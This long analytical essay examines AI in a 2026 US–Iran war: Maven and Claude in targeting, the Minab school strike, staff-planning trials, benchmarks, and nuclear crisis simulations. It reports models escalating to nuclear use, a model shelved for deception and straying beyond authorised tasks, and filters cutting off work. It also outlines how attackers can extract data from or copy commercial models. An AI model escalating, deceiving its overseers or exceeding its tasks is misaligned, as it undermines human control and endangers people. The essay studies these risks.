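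Accounts differ on how much Claude did. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, and that two people familiar with its use attributed the faster pace to combining Maven with Claude. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, but their account does not specify which part of Maven did this.

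Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Claude was not the main driver of target selection, and that Maven is not best understood as an "AI targeting system". Al-Monitor (2026) says Claude's contribution was to let people use Maven in natural language. All these accounts are compatible with Claude having helped people search, sort and summarise, but they don't establish whether it ever proposed a target that no analyst or narrow program had already found.

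### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had hit 5,500 by 11 March. Pentagon figures put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. (A strike and a target are not the same thing, since forces can hit one target several times.)

CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons can't both describe the number of targets struck. If the pace only doubled or tripled, the United States could already hit several hundred targets a day in 2003, rather than the one hundred that a tenfold increase implies. The tenfold figure may describe how quickly staff can prepare targets, the part Maven speeds up most directly.

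The first day is a poor measure of the software because the planners had a long time to prepare. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" building target lists, and the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Forces can strike the targets on a finished list about as fast as their aircraft and missiles allow. Maven's speed would have mattered more in the following weeks, when staff had to find new targets and follow ones that moved. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* finds that the scale and pace of the campaign were new, but that several militaries had already used AI in targeting for years.

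### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in southern Iran was hit on the morning of 28 February, as parents were hurrying to collect their children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Eight munitions experts told The Washington Post that a video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Israel nor Iran has any. An official quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault.

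The school building once belonged to an Iranian naval base next door. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrances. Just Security reports that the school had a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink, and that it had been visible online for years.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets and assigns an agency to keep each entry current. According to Just Security, the DIA's data still labelled the school as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used those data to create coordinates without checking them against recent images. Some details remain uncertain, as one of The Washington Post's sources said the building was on the list as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the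 same area.

The second explanation is that people ignored warnings. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that staff were under pressure and first updated the targets that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for the school, were still out of date when the war began. This account is specific, but it depends on a few anonymous sources.

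An earlier warning apparently never reached the commanders. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted the changes to the building in 2019 in a software tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry.

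The third explanation, over-reliance on AI, is the least supported. O'Connor says media reports have attributed it to US officials, but doesn't say which program people relied on or for what. A former senior defence official warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and said they would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

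If the entry was wrong before Maven received it, Maven did not create the error, but it might still have contributed to the mistake by moving the building up the list or by displaying precise coordinates without showing how old the underlying information was. Coordinates can be exact to the metre and still be those of a school, and Kane and Chaudhry worry that this sort of precision encourages people to defer to a machine. There is no public evidence that this happened at Minab.

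The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, and Central Command has held it since. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed because failures going back years needed further investigation. About two dozen Democratic senators have demanded an unclassified account, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a renewed demand in July. Trump said that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

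### What could have caught the error

On the reported facts, several simple checks could have stopped the strike:

| Check | What it needs | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the date of the intelligence with a limit | A one-line rule | Databases gave warnings, and commanders bypassed them |
| Show the analyst's 2019 note beside the target | A link between two systems | The link did not exist |
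| Compare old and recent images of the building | An analyst, or a narrow image model | Officers did not check current images |
| Look the site up on public maps and websites | A search program or a person | Unknown |

The date rule existed, but commanders could ignore it, as pilots can ignore TCAS. The Pentagon could make the rule binding by having the system block the release of an old entry until a named officer had looked at a recent picture. Such a rule would be easy to test and would apply whether a person, a narrow program or a language model had proposed the target.

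A binding rule might be impractical, though. Xinhua's summary suggests that the databases flagged information on Iranian targets generally as needing updates. A warning on nearly every entry doesn't help anyone find the few dangerous ones, and commanders who have to hit 1,000 targets would be tempted to approve exceptions in bulk. Auto GCAS rarely intervenes without need, and a target database could likewise block only the entries where recent images show a change, such as a new fence or entrance.

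Waiting is also safer here than in air defence, because buildings don't move. If staff had time to update only some of the target entries, commanders could have struck those targets first and left the rest until somebody had checked them. The delay could have let soldiers and boats at a base scatter after the first attack, but that probably would have mattered little for a target whose entry the staff had ranked too low to update before the war.

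Given access, a language model might have read the 2019 note, found the school's website and flagged the painted sports field as odd for a naval building, even if nobody had foreseen those particular clues. A narrow model trained to find missile launchers would not flag a playground, because that is outside its task. But the analyst who wrote the note had already understood the change. The warning failed because it was not connected to the database and nobody acted on it. A language model without access to the note would have missed the warning, as the commanders did.

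Engineers could also train a narrow model to recognise schools and clinics. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them. On this view, the narrow programs in Maven are limited less by their narrowness than by the tasks chosen for them. Their makers specified the job of finding targets in great detail and gave much less attention to identifying what must not be struck.

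### What speed did to human checking

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Military lawyers normally review each target, and a senior commander approves it. It isn't known who approved the school as a target. If the usual procedure was followed, at least one person had the authority to reject it but lacked the information or time to see why they should.

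If 20 people, the size of the team in the Army exercises, divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each spent eight hours checking them, they would have just under ten minutes per target. That may be enough to look at a recent image, but hardly enough to find a note in an unconnected system. A team of 2,000 would have 16 hours per target. The real planners had months before the war to check their list, and the number of people who checked it is not public, so these figures only illustrate what happens when an army uses faster software to save staff as well as time.

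Faster targeting software causes more deaths per target only if the checking gets worse. To use invented rates, if one entry in 1,000 on a target list has become a civilian building, an army that strikes 13,000 different sites will face about 13 such entries, whether it takes a month or a year. Careful reviewers who catch 90% of them would let one or two through, while reviewers so rushed that they catch only half would let through six or seven.

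Some evidence suggests that the campaign's speed limited human review of targets. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that, given the campaign's speed and scale, older targets may not have received updated checks. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review a target. Fortune (2026) quotes the war scholar Craig Jones as saying that the machine recommends targets in some ways faster than "the speed of thought". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. None of these sources gives a measured error rate. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or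 judgment quality", but its figures cover speed and staffing, not accuracy.

The military could measure accuracy by studying its strikes afterwards. Lewis considers this more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision, because a military that doesn't check its results can't tell whether a tool is making things better or worse. After a notable strike, DIA analysts usually review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review for Minab by early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. But Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to that investigation's interviews while its officers were still approving strikes, decisions that the interviews might have informed.

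### Threat warnings in two to three seconds

Air Force Special Operations Command used AI for a much smaller job in the same war. Some of the best intelligence on Iranian air defences was Top Secret, and crews could receive only a Secret version of it. People used to take 20 to 30 minutes to prepare that version and get it to a cockpit or a drone's ground station. A team of nine built a tool that does it in two to three seconds, according to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026).

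A drone flying at 200 knots covers 67 to 100 nautical miles in 20 to 30 minutes, so it could fly into range of a missile battery long before the warning arrived. In three seconds it covers about 300 metres.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the command, told senators in May that "we have data that indicates that we've saved a lot of aircraft", but he has not published the data. To support the claim, his staff would have to estimate which aircraft would have been shot down without the warnings, and a crew that turns away from a missile battery never finds out whether the battery would have fired. By the time Conley spoke, Iranian fire had brought down two US aircraft, not counting the fighters lost to friendly fire over Kuwait. So few losses are consistent with his claim, but also with weak Iranian defences or good planning. The gain in speed is much easier to believe, because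 anyone with access to the system can measure it.

Conley spoke of "artificial intelligence tools" and "bots", terms that could cover many kinds of software, but the task is narrow. The tool takes in a report, keeps what the crew needs, such as the type of threat and its position, and removes whatever would reveal how the United States got the information. If the reports have fixed fields, ordinary code can do this. If analysts write them as free text, a language model would help extract the facts, and fixed code could then pass on only a short list of fields, much as a checker limits a drone commander's orders.

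Testers can also judge the output, because most cases have a right answer. They can run the tool on several thousand old reports that officers converted by hand and compare its versions with the officers', checking separately for missing threats and for secrets that should have been removed.

Speed reduced human checking here too. Conley said that people were "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", and nobody can review a message in the two or three seconds before it reaches the crew. But a mistake does less damage than in targeting. A false warning sends an aircraft on an unnecessary detour, and a leaked detail still reaches only people cleared for Secret information. A missed threat is more serious, especially if crews come to treat an empty screen as proof that the sky is safe, but the tool can't fire at anything and the pilot can still doubt it.

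### When the targets ran out

By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping in November. Feldstein thinks that American leaders confused the speed and scale of their strikes with progress towards winning, and points out that the targeting systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory.

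Maven's ranking tools can compare two aircraft by distance and fuel because those are numbers. Narrow software could not have calculated the value of destroying one more radar, because that depends on what Iran's leaders would do next. This judgment belongs to the highest level of coordination, and a language model will at least produce an assessment if asked.

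## General-purpose models in war games and staff planning

A language model's assessment of what Iran's leaders will do next is easy to get but hard to check, because the war happens only once. Researchers and soldiers have therefore tested models in exercises, in invented crises and against checklists written by military planners. Models change so fast that each result has to be interpreted in light of the model's age.

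### Staff officers with an AI assistant

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two US Army War College exercises from July 2025. Participants used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on a classified network.

Officers on a staff course played a war game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using AI at first, but the team turned to Donovan, an AI tool, as soon as the rules allowed. Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limits on the team's resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

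In the other exercise, trainee strategists worked out a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Donovan's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students settled on. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and the lead facilitator had to point out that neither Donovan's recommendations nor the students' took it into account. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models extend patterns from past data and that their design leaves them unable to deal with unprecedented problems.

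The Pacific game is a believable case of automation bias, though Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The Taiwan case is weaker because the students also missed the point, and the facilitator caught it by reasoning from precedent, having seen earlier classes make the same omission. Later results also count against the general claim about design. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a mathematical problem open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. These proofs don't show that the models plan well, though, because a computer can check a proof line by line and nothing comparable exists for a policy on Taiwan.

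A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools more cautiously in a large field exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), written by three of the brigade's staff officers for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes the results. The plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while a transcription tool recorded it. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, leaving the units below them two-thirds of the available time.

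The AI tools' output contained wrong unit names, map lines in the wrong sequence, travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, and control measures that were not in the original order. Control measures are the lines and areas that mark where units must stop or may fire, so an invented one could lead soldiers to shoot at their own side. The officers say that section chiefs caught these errors, but they don't say how many there were, and any errors the staff missed can't be counted.

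Simple software could catch many of these errors. It could check unit names against a list, check control measures against the higher headquarters' order, and recalculate the travel times. But it would miss a correctly formatted sentence that changed the commander's meaning, as it would with spoken orders to drones.

The brigade did not let AI write courses of action, so the exercise reveals little about how well a model would plan. Lajeunesse and colleagues present this as a deliberate choice that follows Army doctrine, while the brigade's commander told Breaking Defense (2026) that AI wasn't helpful for writing them but could help test one beforehand. The staff did find AI useful for generating awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

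A trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal, likewise found AI helpful with text-heavy work but dependent on people for realism and final judgment. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes a more ambitious experimental tool, COA-GPT, meant to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. In *IFPV* (2026), a language-model planner whose plans were tested in a simulated fight before approval had a 19.4% higher mission success rate than one that planned in a single step. That result comes from simulation, but it fits the evidence from drone swarms that checks improve a model's plans.

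### What current models leave out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which Scale AI researchers published in October, is the most demanding recent test of staff work. It covers mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. For each of ten invented crises, the model reads ten to twelve documents, some of which contain unconfirmed reports or figures that don't match, and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote 1,257 requirements across the ten crises, and another language model marks each brief against the requirements for its crisis.

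The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Briefs from the main group of models met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, 49% of those that involved combining several facts, and 33% of those that called for a judgment not stated in any document. The models did worst at identifying what information the commander would still need and which decisions lay ahead.

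About 60% of the missed requirements were plain omissions. In one crisis, a table listed seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". A staff officer could not plan from that phrase, though a reader would find nothing wrong with it. Omissions like this are harder to spot than false statements because there is no sentence to check.

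Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to high didn't fix this. It changed their scores by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and sometimes lowered them. Removing the word limit helped somewhat, which suggests the models had left out some things they could have included.

The 62% is hard to interpret because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison. Experts also disagree about what a good brief contains. Four qualified planners marked a sample of 190 items and split evenly on 26. The best tool in the Air Force's DASH experiments scored 97%, but that figure measured whether plans were valid, and a valid plan can still leave things out.

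### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also had language models run countries in simulated nuclear crises. Nobody in this field proposes using them that way, but the tendencies a model shows in these simulations could also affect its advice when it summarises intelligence or drafts options.

In early simulations at Stanford in 2024, older versions of ChatGPT and Claude, along with Meta's Llama-2, readily escalated conflicts, sometimes to nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

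In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. Every turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options described in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with battlefield nuclear use starting at 450.

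At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 looked restrained in games without a deadline, where its median peak score was 175. In games with a deadline, the median was 900. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the increase. Two of GPT-5.2's games reached all-out nuclear war, a score of 1,000, but the model didn't choose it in either. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and this raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

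Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the training text is responsible. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about backing down. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models and very little about how human leaders would behave.

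League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the rules of the games instead. The two Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the models set their own goals. The models avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models describe their moves freely, whereas Payne had them choose from a menu, and they accept that they can't tell which difference from Payne's setup mattered.

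Payne's rules give some support to League and Dawson's suspicion. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game, so a model that plays to win has little reason to concede anything. But the rules were the same for every model, so they can't explain why GPT-5.2 and Gemini behaved so differently. Even if League and Dawson are right, the finding matters in practice, because a real staff would also give a model an objective, probably one much like "settle this on our terms".

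These games can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and what tends to trigger it, but the 95% is not an estimate of how often the same model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real commander. It would help to compare models with people. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés played against an AI-powered opponent, after which they and specialists on Russia assessed how plausible its behaviour was.

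### The same question, a different answer

A commander may reasonably expect an adviser to give the same answer to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9,514 multiple-choice questions five times each, for a total of about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of those answers were threats.

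All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The 43% can make the models seem less consistent than they are. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give that answer five times in a row on only about 44% of questions (0.85^5). Still, an officer who asked such a model once would get an unusual answer about one time in seven. The researchers had left some randomness in the models' output and shuffled the options each time. An army could reduce the randomness, but the model might then repeat a bad answer. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

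The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the variation between countries may reflect their real nuclear policies.

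*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that wording had a much larger effect. It tested nine models in three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. Each model advised the only nuclear-armed country in a contest over resources and picked a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch that guaranteed victory. In the scenario where its country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

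Touchent then kept the English prompt and the strategic situation the same, but added an instruction about which language to reason in. The launch rate was 93% when Claude was told to reason in English and 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. Even telling Claude to reason in English, the language of the prompt, more than doubled the launch rate compared with giving no instruction.

Five other models launched in most runs regardless of the language. Touchent presented the task as an academic board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, so the launch rates may not carry over to a request that looks real. The three of these 2026 crisis experiments whose models are named all used models that have since been replaced. These experiments are better evidence that small changes can matter than of how much such changes matter in the newest models.

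### The case for breadth

Narrow software could not have attempted most of these tasks. One of the MA-Bench crises concerns a US operation to protect civilians in Cuba. The planning documents also contain an instruction to prepare for regime change, and the staff must keep that work separate from the protective operation, both in fact and in appearance. No engineer would have written a data field for this distinction, and the evidence is spread across orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance, mostly in ordinary prose. Current models miss a great deal in such material, but they met 57% of the requirements that the experts rated critically important.

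Intent also changes while a staff is working. In the Fort Polk exercise, every refinement of the plan meant changes to timelines, task lists and rehearsal materials, and the AI tools took over much of the work to keep these consistent. The officers used the time they saved to judge the plan. An operations officer may also do better starting with a flawed draft than with an empty page, as long as somebody checks the draft.

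Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, accept that language models can have a place in war games and staff planning but want every use confined to a defined set of tasks. They criticise demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to vehicles, because soldiers will use such a tool for jobs that nobody has tested it on. This argument doesn't depend on how capable the models of 2024 were, since a more capable model would probably tempt people to use it for even more untested jobs.

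The Fort Polk brigade used AI roughly as Probasco and colleagues advise. It gave AI five kinds of job, mostly clerical, and kept it away from the commander's decisions. This approach still makes use of AI's ability to read ordinary language, but it gives up most of the hoped-for help with unforeseen situations, because people still decide what to do about them.

### Facts, refusals and authorised tasks

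The newest planning results suggest that current models overstate what they know more often than they make things up. In MA-Bench, false or unsupported content accounted for only 1.6% of missed requirements, although the method left 28% unclassified. The experts had also listed mistakes to avoid in a brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Models made these mistakes just over a quarter of the time they could have, and 44% of the time in the part of the brief that lists known facts. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, but averaged 3.1 per brief, of which 1.4 were critical.

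The counts of critical mistakes are less certain than the counts of omissions. In a small sample, the AI judge reported a critical mistake in about 10 of 22 cases, while most of the human planners saw one in only about 2. The planners found the scoring of these items confusing, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected some of the wording, so the true rate is unclear.

A model can also fail by stopping before it finishes. A content filter cut off all of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs on one crisis and four out of five on another, mid-sentence and without explanation. An unfinished brief is safer than a bad plan, but a staff that relied on the model would discover the problem during a crisis.

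Staying within authorised tasks is a separate problem, and newer models are not necessarily better at it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

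The decision is some evidence that testing works, since the company found the problem before release. The company brought out a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision also means an army can't assume the next version of a model will be at least as controllable as the one it tested. Deception would be especially damaging in staff work. The section chiefs at Fort Polk were checking for careless errors, and a model that misreported what it had done could get past those checks.

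### Two planners with the same average

Suppose a narrow planner and a general-purpose one each produce 1,000 plans, of which 970 are right. The narrow planner's 30 bad plans are all among its 50 that involve a river crossing, a task testers had already found it handled poorly. The general-purpose planner's 30 bad plans follow no pattern that anyone has found.

The staff has time to check 50 plans carefully, and careful checking catches 90% of bad ones. With the narrow planner, officers check the river crossings and miss three bad plans. With the general-purpose planner, they can only check 50 plans at random. These will include one or two bad ones, so nearly 29 bad plans will get through. To miss only three, they would have to check all 1,000 plans, which is 20 times as much work.

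A higher average may not change which planner is the better choice. If the general-purpose planner got 990 plans right, between nine and ten bad ones would still get through, about three times as many as with the narrow planner.

But the comparison assumes that the narrow planner fails only at river crossings. If the war also produced seven or more situations that the planner's designers never considered, and the planner failed in all of them without warning, it would do worse than the general-purpose planner with 990 correct plans. Narrow software has failed in unexpected ways before, as the Patriot did at Dhahran. The choice depends heavily on how often unforeseen situations arise, and on whether the narrow planner can recognise them and hand them to a person.

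An average also counts all failures equally, however serious they are. A plan that wastes fuel and one that sends a company into its own artillery fire would each count as one bad plan in 1,000. MA-Bench does weight its items, and its scale defines the worst mistakes as ones that partial credit must not offset. But such a mistake subtracts 9 points and meeting a critically important requirement adds 9, so meeting one more of these requirements can offset a disastrous error.

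Testers can find weaknesses that were previously unknown. Anyone who had tried GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would have rated it the most restrained of the three models. Now that the effect of deadlines is known, an army could test for it and give extra scrutiny to advice produced under time pressure. But it would have to search for weaknesses again in each new model, and in 2026 new models came out every few months.

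## The dispute over whether the military needs general-purpose models

An army that has to search every new model for weaknesses could decide not to use general-purpose models. Safety engineers, scholars of policing and companies that sell military software all recommend something like this, but for quite different reasons, so answering one group's argument may not answer the others.

### Whether a general-purpose model can have a safety case

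The argument from safety engineering starts in the nuclear industry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, separated two questions. Engineers can estimate how many people a reactor is likely to kill, but the public and its representatives have to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. Once a limit is set, engineers can test a design against it.

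Khlaaf and West say that nobody has set such a limit for military AI, and that AI companies have used looser ideas of safety instead. The AI Now Institute, where both work, adds that evaluators can assess whether a military system is safe only for a specified use. For example, testers can check whether a program mistakes a returning aircraft for a missile less than once in a million flights, but not whether a chatbot is safe for "military use". The institute thinks there is a strong case for a moratorium on military AI until developers can supply evidence that their systems are safe for specific uses.

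This argument depends on a general-purpose model having no specified use. Its maker sells it without one, but a buyer can specify one. OpenAI's planned job in the drone contest, translating spoken orders into digital instructions, is about as specific as many jobs that narrow software does. The question is then whether evidence about that one use can be trusted.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, the paper on policing, would classify systems strictly, by "the model, not the wrapper". A general-purpose model with a single job would still count as general-purpose. If such a model performs any step in a chain, the whole chain would count as general-purpose too.

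That seems right for some chains and too strict for others. If a checker limits a drone translator to a short list of instructions, engineers know the worst instruction that can get through. But when a model summarises intelligence for a commander, no later step limits what the summary can leave out, so calling the tool a summariser doesn't make it narrow.

AI Now's argument also gives narrow software less support than it might seem to. Its main examples of dangerous military AI are Gospel and Lavender, targeting systems that Israel used in Gaza, and neither is a general-purpose model. The lack of an agreed risk limit is a problem for these two systems as well.

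Khlaaf and West reject "as good as a person" as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. That is a good reason to look beyond average error rates. But people also make fatal mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did, and a commander who has to choose between a model and an exhausted staff needs some way to compare them.

Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, says that a system for safety-critical use must at least be accurate and give the same output whenever it gets the same input. The engineer Missy Cummings, whose work Carchidi discusses, argues that generative AI meets neither condition. Cummings would ban it from influencing the control, activation, supervision or direction of any weapon. Taken literally, the ban would cover using generative AI to translate a spoken order for an armed drone, however well the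 output is checked.

Cummings also argues that the military spent 30 years developing drones before they matured, while generative AI went almost straight from the laboratory to wide use and skipped the stage in which engineers test a technology in increasingly realistic conditions. This is a reason to do the missing testing, and the argument gets weaker as people do it. Carchidi wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into systems that combine learned models with explicit rules and logic, which is a milder proposal than a ban. The checked drone translator fits his description of these systems fairly well.

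### What an enemy can learn from a commercial model

A second argument from AI Now is about security. Armed forces often train commercial models further on military data. An enemy can't easily reach the military version, but can get access to the commercial one. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) explain that an attacker who only sends questions and studies the answers can find out whether a particular text was in the training data, recover some of that data, or train a copy of the model. None of this requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models.

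An enemy with a good copy could also practise misleading it, then try the same tricks on the military version. Two models with the same origin probably share many weaknesses, but further training may remove some, and the military version may receive different inputs, so it is uncertain how well the tricks would work. An army could measure how well they carry over by attacking its own models.

Narrow software has weaknesses too. An enemy can jam GPS, or capture a missile and study its seeker. But narrow software gives an attacker fewer ways in, since a program that accepts only range, bearing and speed can't follow instructions hidden in a document. The security argument therefore favours narrow tools. It is also consistent with using a general-purpose model that the government trained for itself and never let outsiders use, though such a model would be very expensive.

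Since Khlaaf and colleagues published *Mind the Gap*, models have proved theorems that no person had proved, which undermines the paper's claim that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data.

### Narrow tools wherever they are viable

The policing paper's rule of "technological parsimony" avoids any claim about what general-purpose models can never do. An agency should use a narrow tool if the data, methods and expertise to build one are available. Otherwise it may use a general-purpose model, but it should record why no narrow tool would do. (The paper also recommends that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have worked out how to evaluate them for police work.)

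One argument for this rule is that narrow tools are hard to build. Building one produces much of the information that testers need, and the slow pace has kept the number of tools low enough for regulators to examine them. Putting a general-purpose model to a new use takes only as long as writing a prompt, so an office can start relying on the model for a task before anyone has studied that task.

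The paper's argument about human review is more original. An officer who receives a risk score can weigh it against information the program didn't have. If a model writes the whole analysis, the officer can find its errors only by already knowing the right analysis, which makes the model unnecessary, or by working it out again, which means the model saved no work.

This is true of some errors. The staff at Fort Polk could check a travel time without rewriting the order that contained it. But a reader has to go back to the documents to find omissions, which were the main failing in the MA-Bench planning test. Thorough review of that kind of work would take up much of the time the model saved.

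The rule's practical effect depends on what counts as a "viable" narrow tool. The paper expects that in many cases none will be viable, because the data don't exist, the task is too new or a tool would cost too much. Narrow tools are clearly viable for collision avoidance and weapon assignment, but not for a brief on an invented crisis in Cuba. Jobs like spotting schools near a target are less clear, because a narrow tool is possible but nobody has asked for one. An office in a hurry could write "no narrow tool available" on every form. The rule would work better if someone outside the office reviewed those answers, then reviewed them again each year, since some tools, like those in the DASH experiments, now take only weeks to build.

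### Companies that build AI for war

Some of the loudest objections to commercial models come from their competitors. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* interviews several, including Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator who co-founded Smack Technologies. Markoff describes a large operation as a long list of strikes, sensors and escorts in which one task has to happen a set number of seconds before another. He says models like Claude can't do the detailed calculations of time and space that this requires. Smack had just raised $32 million to build an alternative, so he has a financial interest in the claim.

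Independent evidence, such as the 2025 study of robot planning, supports part of his claim. That evidence is a reason to use a conventional planner for the calculations, but a language model can still pass the problem to the planner and read the result.

Markoff also told Defense One, "There is no training set for World War Three, right?" His own company's models don't have one either, so he says experts have to encode what they know, including knowledge that isn't in the manuals. That should help with familiar problems, but it helps less with things the experts forget to mention, as with the missing weather data in DASH.

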